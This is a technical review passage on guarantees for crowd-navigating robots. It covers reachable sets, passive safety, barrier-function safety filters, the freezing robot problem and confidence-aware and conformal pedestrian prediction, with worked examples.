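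This kind of learning suits a lasting local custom better than one unusual person. Somebody must also already know the custom, because the designers wrote the rule into the reward as a penalty of 0.25 for breaking it, while the simulated people kept following ORCA. The robot can choose only among actions that the frozen policy can produce, and Nagahisa and colleagues suspect that the real robot's lower top speed gave it fewer actions to choose from. They have not yet tested the method among real pedestrians.

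### Whether recognition comes in time

The central objection to recognising unfamiliar motion is that the robot has to observe it first. A conformal radius grows only after a prediction has failed, and a detector like that of Pohland and colleagues needs some history of each person's movements, so some dangerous encounters are over before the robot can adapt. In the worked example, the radius takes 2.25 s to catch up, and a person running at 2 m/s covers 4.5 m in that time. If she starts from 2 m away, a CrowdNav robot has to begin dodging within 0.63 s, which leaves time for two updates. Even with the largest of Yao and colleagues' step sizes, two failed predictions add only 36 cm to the radius.

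Yao and colleagues start every newcomer with a radius of 0.1 m for predictions one step ahead and 0.5 m for those five steps ahead. Choosing larger values, to be relaxed as each person proves predictable, would in practice make the robot equally cautious with everyone, because the radius shrinks much more slowly than it grows. At 1 cm per hit, a radius of 0.5 m takes 40 steps, or 10 s, to shrink to 0.1 m, and most passers-by have gone by then.

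The robot needn't learn about each person from nothing. If the last six commuters all rushed past without looking up, it can give the seventh a wide margin from the start. The software only has to carry errors over from one person to the next, and this approach would suit changes that affect a whole crowd, such as rush hour at a station. Recognition also doesn't have to be perfect. Santjoko and colleagues' robot still nearly always reached its goal when it misjudged many of the people around it.

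Training can also produce caution that doesn't depend on recognising anybody. Yao and colleagues' robot, for example, left the crowd at the start of an episode, before it had much evidence about anyone in it. This makes it hard to tell how much recognition contributes. Pohland and colleagues compared their policy with ones that keep the same distance from everybody, and theirs did best as people became more erratic. However, the fixed-distance policies were standard SARL, so the new policy's advantage may also come from training among noisy people. A cleaner test would run one trained policy twice in the same unfamiliar crowd, once with radii that respond to each person and once with every radius held at its average.

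Carrying over experience from earlier encounters doesn't help with a person who behaves like everyone else until she is a metre away and then steps in front of the robot. Until then, the robot has no history of prediction errors for her or for the people before her. To be safe, it would have to plan for everything she could physically do, which could make it freeze.

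## What can be guaranteed about motion nobody modelled

A robot can plan for everything that people could physically do if it has a limit on how fast they move, and it doesn't need a pedestrian model. If nobody exceeds a speed $u$, then $t$ seconds from now each person will be within a distance $ut$ of where she is now, whether she walks on, turns back or stops. This disc, called her reachable set, contains every position she could occupy at that time. A robot that stays clear of everyone's reachable set at every moment can't touch anybody, even if people move in ways that no simulator has ever produced.

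### How much floor the worst case takes up

Let $r$ be the combined radius of the robot and a person. The robot's centre then has to stay at least $r+ut$ from where each person's centre is now, so $N$ people exclude it from discs with a total area of

$$A(t)=N\pi(r+ut)^2.$$

The usual CrowdNav room is 12 by 12 m and holds 20 people, with a speed limit of 2 m/s and a combined radius of 0.6 m. Looking 1 s ahead, each person's disc has a radius of 2.6 m, and the discs have a total area of about 425 m², compared with 144 m² for the room. Looking 0.25 s ahead, they total about 76 m². The total passes 144 m² at about 0.46 s.

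These totals overstate how much floor the robot loses, because they count overlapping areas more than once and include the parts of discs that fall outside the room. If people stand at random, and the room's edges are still ignored, the chance that a given spot is outside all 20 of the 1 s discs is $(1-21.2/144)^{20}$, or about 4%. For the 0.25 s discs, it is about 59%. One second ahead, the robot therefore has perhaps 6 m² of permitted floor, in scattered patches that it may not be able to reach in time.

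Looking only 0.25 s ahead leaves the robot more room, but it guarantees nothing about the quarter-second after that, when the robot may have no safe move left. Looking further ahead doesn't solve this, because in open space a person who is faster than the robot can always catch it. Against such a pursuer, every position in an open hall is an "inevitable collision state", a situation that is certain to end in a collision. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reviews work on these states.

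### Being at rest when a collision happens

Passive safety is a weaker guarantee that a robot can keep. It requires the robot to be at rest if a collision happens, so the robot must always be able to stop before anyone could reach it. Suppose it drives at speed $v$ towards a person, takes a time $\delta$ to react and then brakes at a rate $b$. The gap between them has to be at least

$$d=v\delta+\frac{v^2}{2b}+u\Big(\delta+\frac{v}{b}\Big).$$

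The first two terms are the distance the robot covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the person can cover in that time. With $v=1$ m/s, $\delta=0.25$ s, $b=2$ m/s² and $u=2$ m/s, the gap is 2 m.

In the 20-person room, the nearest person is on average 1.34 m from the robot, centre to centre, which leaves a gap of 0.74 m. If that person is straight ahead, the formula limits the robot to 0.19 m/s. At gaps below 0.5 m, it does not allow the robot to approach her at all. Passive safety therefore lets the robot move slowly through a crowd where the stricter rule would leave it almost nowhere to go.

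The guarantee covers only part of what people would want from a safe robot, since somebody can still trip over a stationary one. It also depends on what the sensors can detect. A person hidden behind a pillar has a reachable set too, so the robot has to approach each blind corner as if someone were about to run out.

### Filters for learned policies

A learned policy doesn't obey these rules by itself. A safety filter is a check between the policy and the motors that overrides an unsafe command and lets the others through. Knödler (2025), in *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, develops filters for policies trained by imitation, which can learn considerate behaviour from demonstrations but have no formal safety guarantee. These filters use a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. In a common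 form, the filter picks the permitted command closest to the policy's own:

$$a=\arg\min_{a'}\lVert a'-\pi(o)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\kappa h.$$

The constraint limits how fast the robot may use up its safety margin, and the limit tightens as the margin shrinks.

For example, let $h$ be the gap to a person in metres, with $\kappa=1$ per second, and assume she may come straight at the robot at 2 m/s. At a gap of 3 m, the filter lets the robot approach her at up to 1 m/s. At 2 m, the robot may not approach, and at 1 m, it has to back away at its top speed of 1 m/s. Below 1 m, no command satisfies the constraint because the robot can't retreat fast enough, so the filter has to fall back on something else, such as braking.

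Knödler identifies two difficulties in building these functions: limits on the machine's commands and errors in the model of the machine. The thesis addresses both by evaluating what would happen if a given policy took over, and the resulting filter guarantees safety under the worst disturbance within a stated bound. Knödler tested a practical approximation in simulation and on a quadcopter, treating model errors as disturbances. These tests support the method for errors in a machine's own dynamics, but they don't show how often such a filter would intervene in a crowd.

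The lidar stop on the MINav robots was a much simpler filter for a learned policy. Li and colleagues, whose robot used the elliptical regions, also mention filters trained with conformal prediction for a finished policy. These filters give a statistical guarantee that depends on assumptions about how people behave.

A filter can also cause covariate shift. It may stop the robot half a metre from someone, a state that a policy trained without the filter has rarely encountered. The filter can block the next unsafe command, but it can't ensure that the policy will move the robot out of that position.

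### The freezing-robot argument

The crowded floor in the area example leads to what roboticists call the freezing robot problem. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause argue that predicting people more precisely would do little to help, because the uncertainty of predictions has little to do with the problem.

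Trautman and Krause consider planners that predict each person's path without considering the robot, then look for a route that avoids all of those paths. In a dense crowd, there may be no such route even if every prediction is exactly right. Trautman gives the example of people walking shoulder to shoulder. Suppose four people, each 60 cm wide, walk abreast in a corridor 3 m wide. If they spread out evenly, they leave five gaps of 12 cm, and a robot 40 cm wide can't pass. But if each of them shifts by at most 24 cm, a 60 cm gap opens in the middle. People get through crowds because they make room for one another like this. Trautman and Krause conclude that a robot has to predict how people will respond to it.

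*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes freezing to both excessive uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation. Which matters more depends on density. In the 20-person room, knowing exactly where people will be would reduce the forbidden area to about 23 m². Better prediction would therefore free most of the floor there, but none of it in the corridor.

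Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the argument at lunchtime in a university cafeteria. Their planner predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's. If $f^{R}$ is the robot's path and $f^{1},\dots,f^{n}$ are the people's, the probability of a combination is

$$p(f^{R},f^{1},\dots,f^{n})\;\propto\;\psi(f^{R},f^{1},\dots,f^{n})\;p(f^{R})\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(f^{i}).$$

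Each $p(f^{i})$ describes how a person would move if alone. The factor $\psi$ is small for any combination of paths in which two agents come too close at the same moment, so in the likely combinations both the people and the robot step aside. The robot takes the first step of its own path in the most likely combination, then recalculates.

Over about three months, the researchers collected 488 runs of 6 m each among diners who followed no script. At densities near one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. One that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

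This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real people who were busy having lunch. However, an operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot on every run, and the researchers think this probably influenced the crowd. Diners in denser crowds barely noticed the first version of the robot, so the researchers gave it a bulkier body, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Some of the cooperation may depend on people noticing the robot.

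A robot that doesn't count on people to cooperate won't necessarily freeze, though the argument that it will is strongest for dense crowds that last. The policy that Yao and colleagues trained among people who ignored it nearly always reached its goal in the 20-person room. That crowd was only about a seventh as dense as the busiest cafeteria crowds, and its members kept moving, so a blocked route often reopened if the robot waited.

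A more serious objection is that a robot that relies on people making room has no protection when they don't, as happened to Yao and colleagues' policies, which had trained among considerate people. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) describes linking predictions of people to the robot's plan as necessary to avoid freezing, but this may not be enough to avoid collisions. Knödler also built a planner that uses the social force model to account for how its moves affect pedestrians. The robot could guide people's movements, but Knödler warns that designers must write its objective carefully to keep it from exploiting their cooperation.

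### Widening predictions when the model fails

Between the worst case and full trust in a pedestrian model lies confidence-aware prediction. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, rely on the model while it predicts a person well and spread the predictions out when it doesn't. Their model gives the probability that a person at position $x$ makes move $u_H$ as

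$$P(u_H\mid x;\beta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u_H)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q$ scores how directly a move leads to her presumed goal. A large $\beta$ means that she almost always takes the best move, and $\beta=0$ makes every move equally likely. Other researchers had read $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in the model, and update it after every step she takes.

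Suppose she can step in eight directions. A confident model assigns a 90% probability to the step towards her goal and about 1.4% to each of the others, while a model with no confidence assigns 12.5% to each. If the two models start equally likely, one sideways step lowers the probability of the confident model from 50% to about 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%. The real system compares about ten values of $\beta$ and gradually discounts old observations, so confidence can recover.

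The planner rejects any position where the estimated probability of a collision exceeds 1%. It also allows for the robot's own errors using FaSTrack, a method that calculates in advance the farthest the robot can stray from its planned path under bounded disturbances such as wind. The safety argument therefore assumes the worst case for the robot's tracking error but relies on estimated probabilities for the person's motion.

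Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter. When people walked straight to a known goal, adjusting the confidence made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that adjusted its confidence generally kept further away from them than robots with fixed high or fixed low confidence, and arrived sooner. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, all three robots kept similar distances, but the one that adjusted its confidence arrived several seconds earlier.

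Even at the lowest confidence, the prediction covers much less than the worst case, because a person who steps at random mostly stays near where she started. Suppose she takes four half-second steps at 1 m/s, each in one of eight directions with equal probability. The chance that she ends within half a metre of the point 2 m straight ahead is 21 in 4,096, or about 0.5%. That is below the 1% threshold, so the robot could plan to be at that point. A person walking steadily straight ahead to a shop that isn't in the model would be there at the same time. The robot would probably correct its plan as she approached, but only if it still had time.

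The planner also rates a whole path by its most dangerous moment. A path with ten moments of 0.9% risk each is therefore rated at 0.9%, though its total risk could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate. They also assume that the person doesn't react to the robot.

A more recent version makes the calculation fast enough for several people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, draw 8,192 samples for each person, each with its own goal and level of confidence, and move them all forward at once on a graphics card, which takes 8 ms for one person. They report that this is 300 times faster than plain code on an ordinary processor, though it is only about 29 times faster than compiled code on that processor.

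They then had a wheeled robot patrol a 9.6 by 5.4 m room while up to five people walked between assigned points. Although this crowd was sparser than CrowdNav's, the predictions covered most of the free floor and made the robot too cautious. The researchers therefore ruled out fast movement for anyone standing still. This gave the robot more space, but the predictions no longer included someone standing still who suddenly starts to run. Their planner also tolerated more risk, since it penalised a position only once the probability of a collision there reached 10%.

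Lu and colleagues observed near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and people's actual behaviour. They also saw people adjust to the robot, which isn't included in the model. They don't report a success rate, so the trials show that the method runs in real time among five people but not how safe it is.

### Calibration that depends on the robot's plan

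Conformal prediction doesn't require a particular model of people, but it does assume that new prediction errors resemble those used for calibration. A robot can break this assumption by using the calibrated error bounds to plan its motion. Suppose engineers measure errors while the robot waits at the side of a hall, and 95% of them are below 0.2 m. The robot then plans a route through the middle, using circles of that radius around people's predicted positions. People swerve around the robot, which makes their paths harder to predict, and the circles are now too small for 95% coverage. This is the performative shift described earlier, and it can happen within a single encounter.

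In *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recalibrate for each new plan. Their controller is a conventional planner with a learned trajectory predictor.

1. It predicts where people will go and plans a path as if the predictions were exact.
2. It simulates people reacting to a robot that follows this path.
3. It measures the prediction errors in the simulation and sets a radius for each future step that contains 95% of them.
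4. It plans again, keeping the robot outside the new circles.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, or until the plan and the circles stop changing.

If the plan settles and a feasible path exists, the probability that the robot avoids all $N$ people over the next $T$ steps is at least

$$1-\alpha NT,$$

where $\alpha$ is the miss rate for one person at one step. In the main experiment, $\alpha$ was 0.05, with ten people and five steps, which gives −1.5. A probability can't be negative, so the bound guarantees nothing at these settings. For a 95% guarantee, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.001. That would take at least 999 calibration errors for each step and much larger circles, which brings back the problem of space.

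The bound is more useful for one person at a time. It guarantees that the person's whole five-step path stays inside the circles at least 75% of the time. In 100 simulated tests among ten people, paths stayed inside 93% of the time with the new method and 85% with circles calibrated in advance on people walking without a robot. The success rates were 98% and 99% respectively, so the better coverage didn't reduce failures in this test, though rates this close to 100% leave little room to detect a benefit.

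ORCA moved the people in both the controller's internal simulation and the tests. The experiment therefore shows that recalibration can account for people's reactions when the simulator reproduces them exactly, but it provides little evidence about people who react differently. One round of recalibration worked about as well as ten, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the shared use of ORCA. They expect real people to require more rounds, but more rounds with the wrong simulator may only converge on the wrong circles.

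The formal guarantee also requires the robot to carry out all five steps of its plan, which take 1.25 s, before it plans again. Someone running at 2 m/s covers 2.5 m in that time. The robot can respond sooner if it replans at every step, but Huang and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer holds. When no path fits between the circles, the robot follows its last feasible plan, and the guarantee for that plan ends after five steps.

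### Which assumptions people break

| Method | What it assumes about people | What breaks the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets | Nobody exceeds the speed limit | Someone cycling or sprinting past |
| Passive safety | The same, and the robot detects everyone who could reach it before it stops | Someone running out of a hidden doorway |
| Robust barrier functions | Disturbances stay within a set bound | A harder shove than the designer allowed for |
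| Confidence-aware prediction | The model fits them at some level of confidence, and they don't react to the robot | Someone heading for an unlisted goal, or stepping aside |
| Interaction-aware conformal prediction | They react as the simulated people do | Someone who doesn't look up from a phone |
| Cooperative planning, which has no formal guarantee | They make room | A child who blocks the robot for fun |

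People break the assumed speed limit least often, because their bodies limit how fast they can move. The designer still has to choose the limit, and a higher one requires more space. With a limit of 3 m/s, which would cover most joggers, the robot in the braking example needs a gap of 2.75 m instead of 2 m to drive at full speed.

Ordinary behaviour can break the assumptions about how people react. A woman reading her phone as she walks stays well below 2 m/s, but she won't make room for the robot or dodge it as an ORCA walker would. Passive safety still applies, because it doesn't assume she has noticed the robot.

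Passive safety doesn't cover a push. Somebody can shove a passively safe robot into the person behind it even after it has stopped in time and applied its brakes. The robot is then moving when it hits that person, although neither the policy nor the filter commanded it to move.
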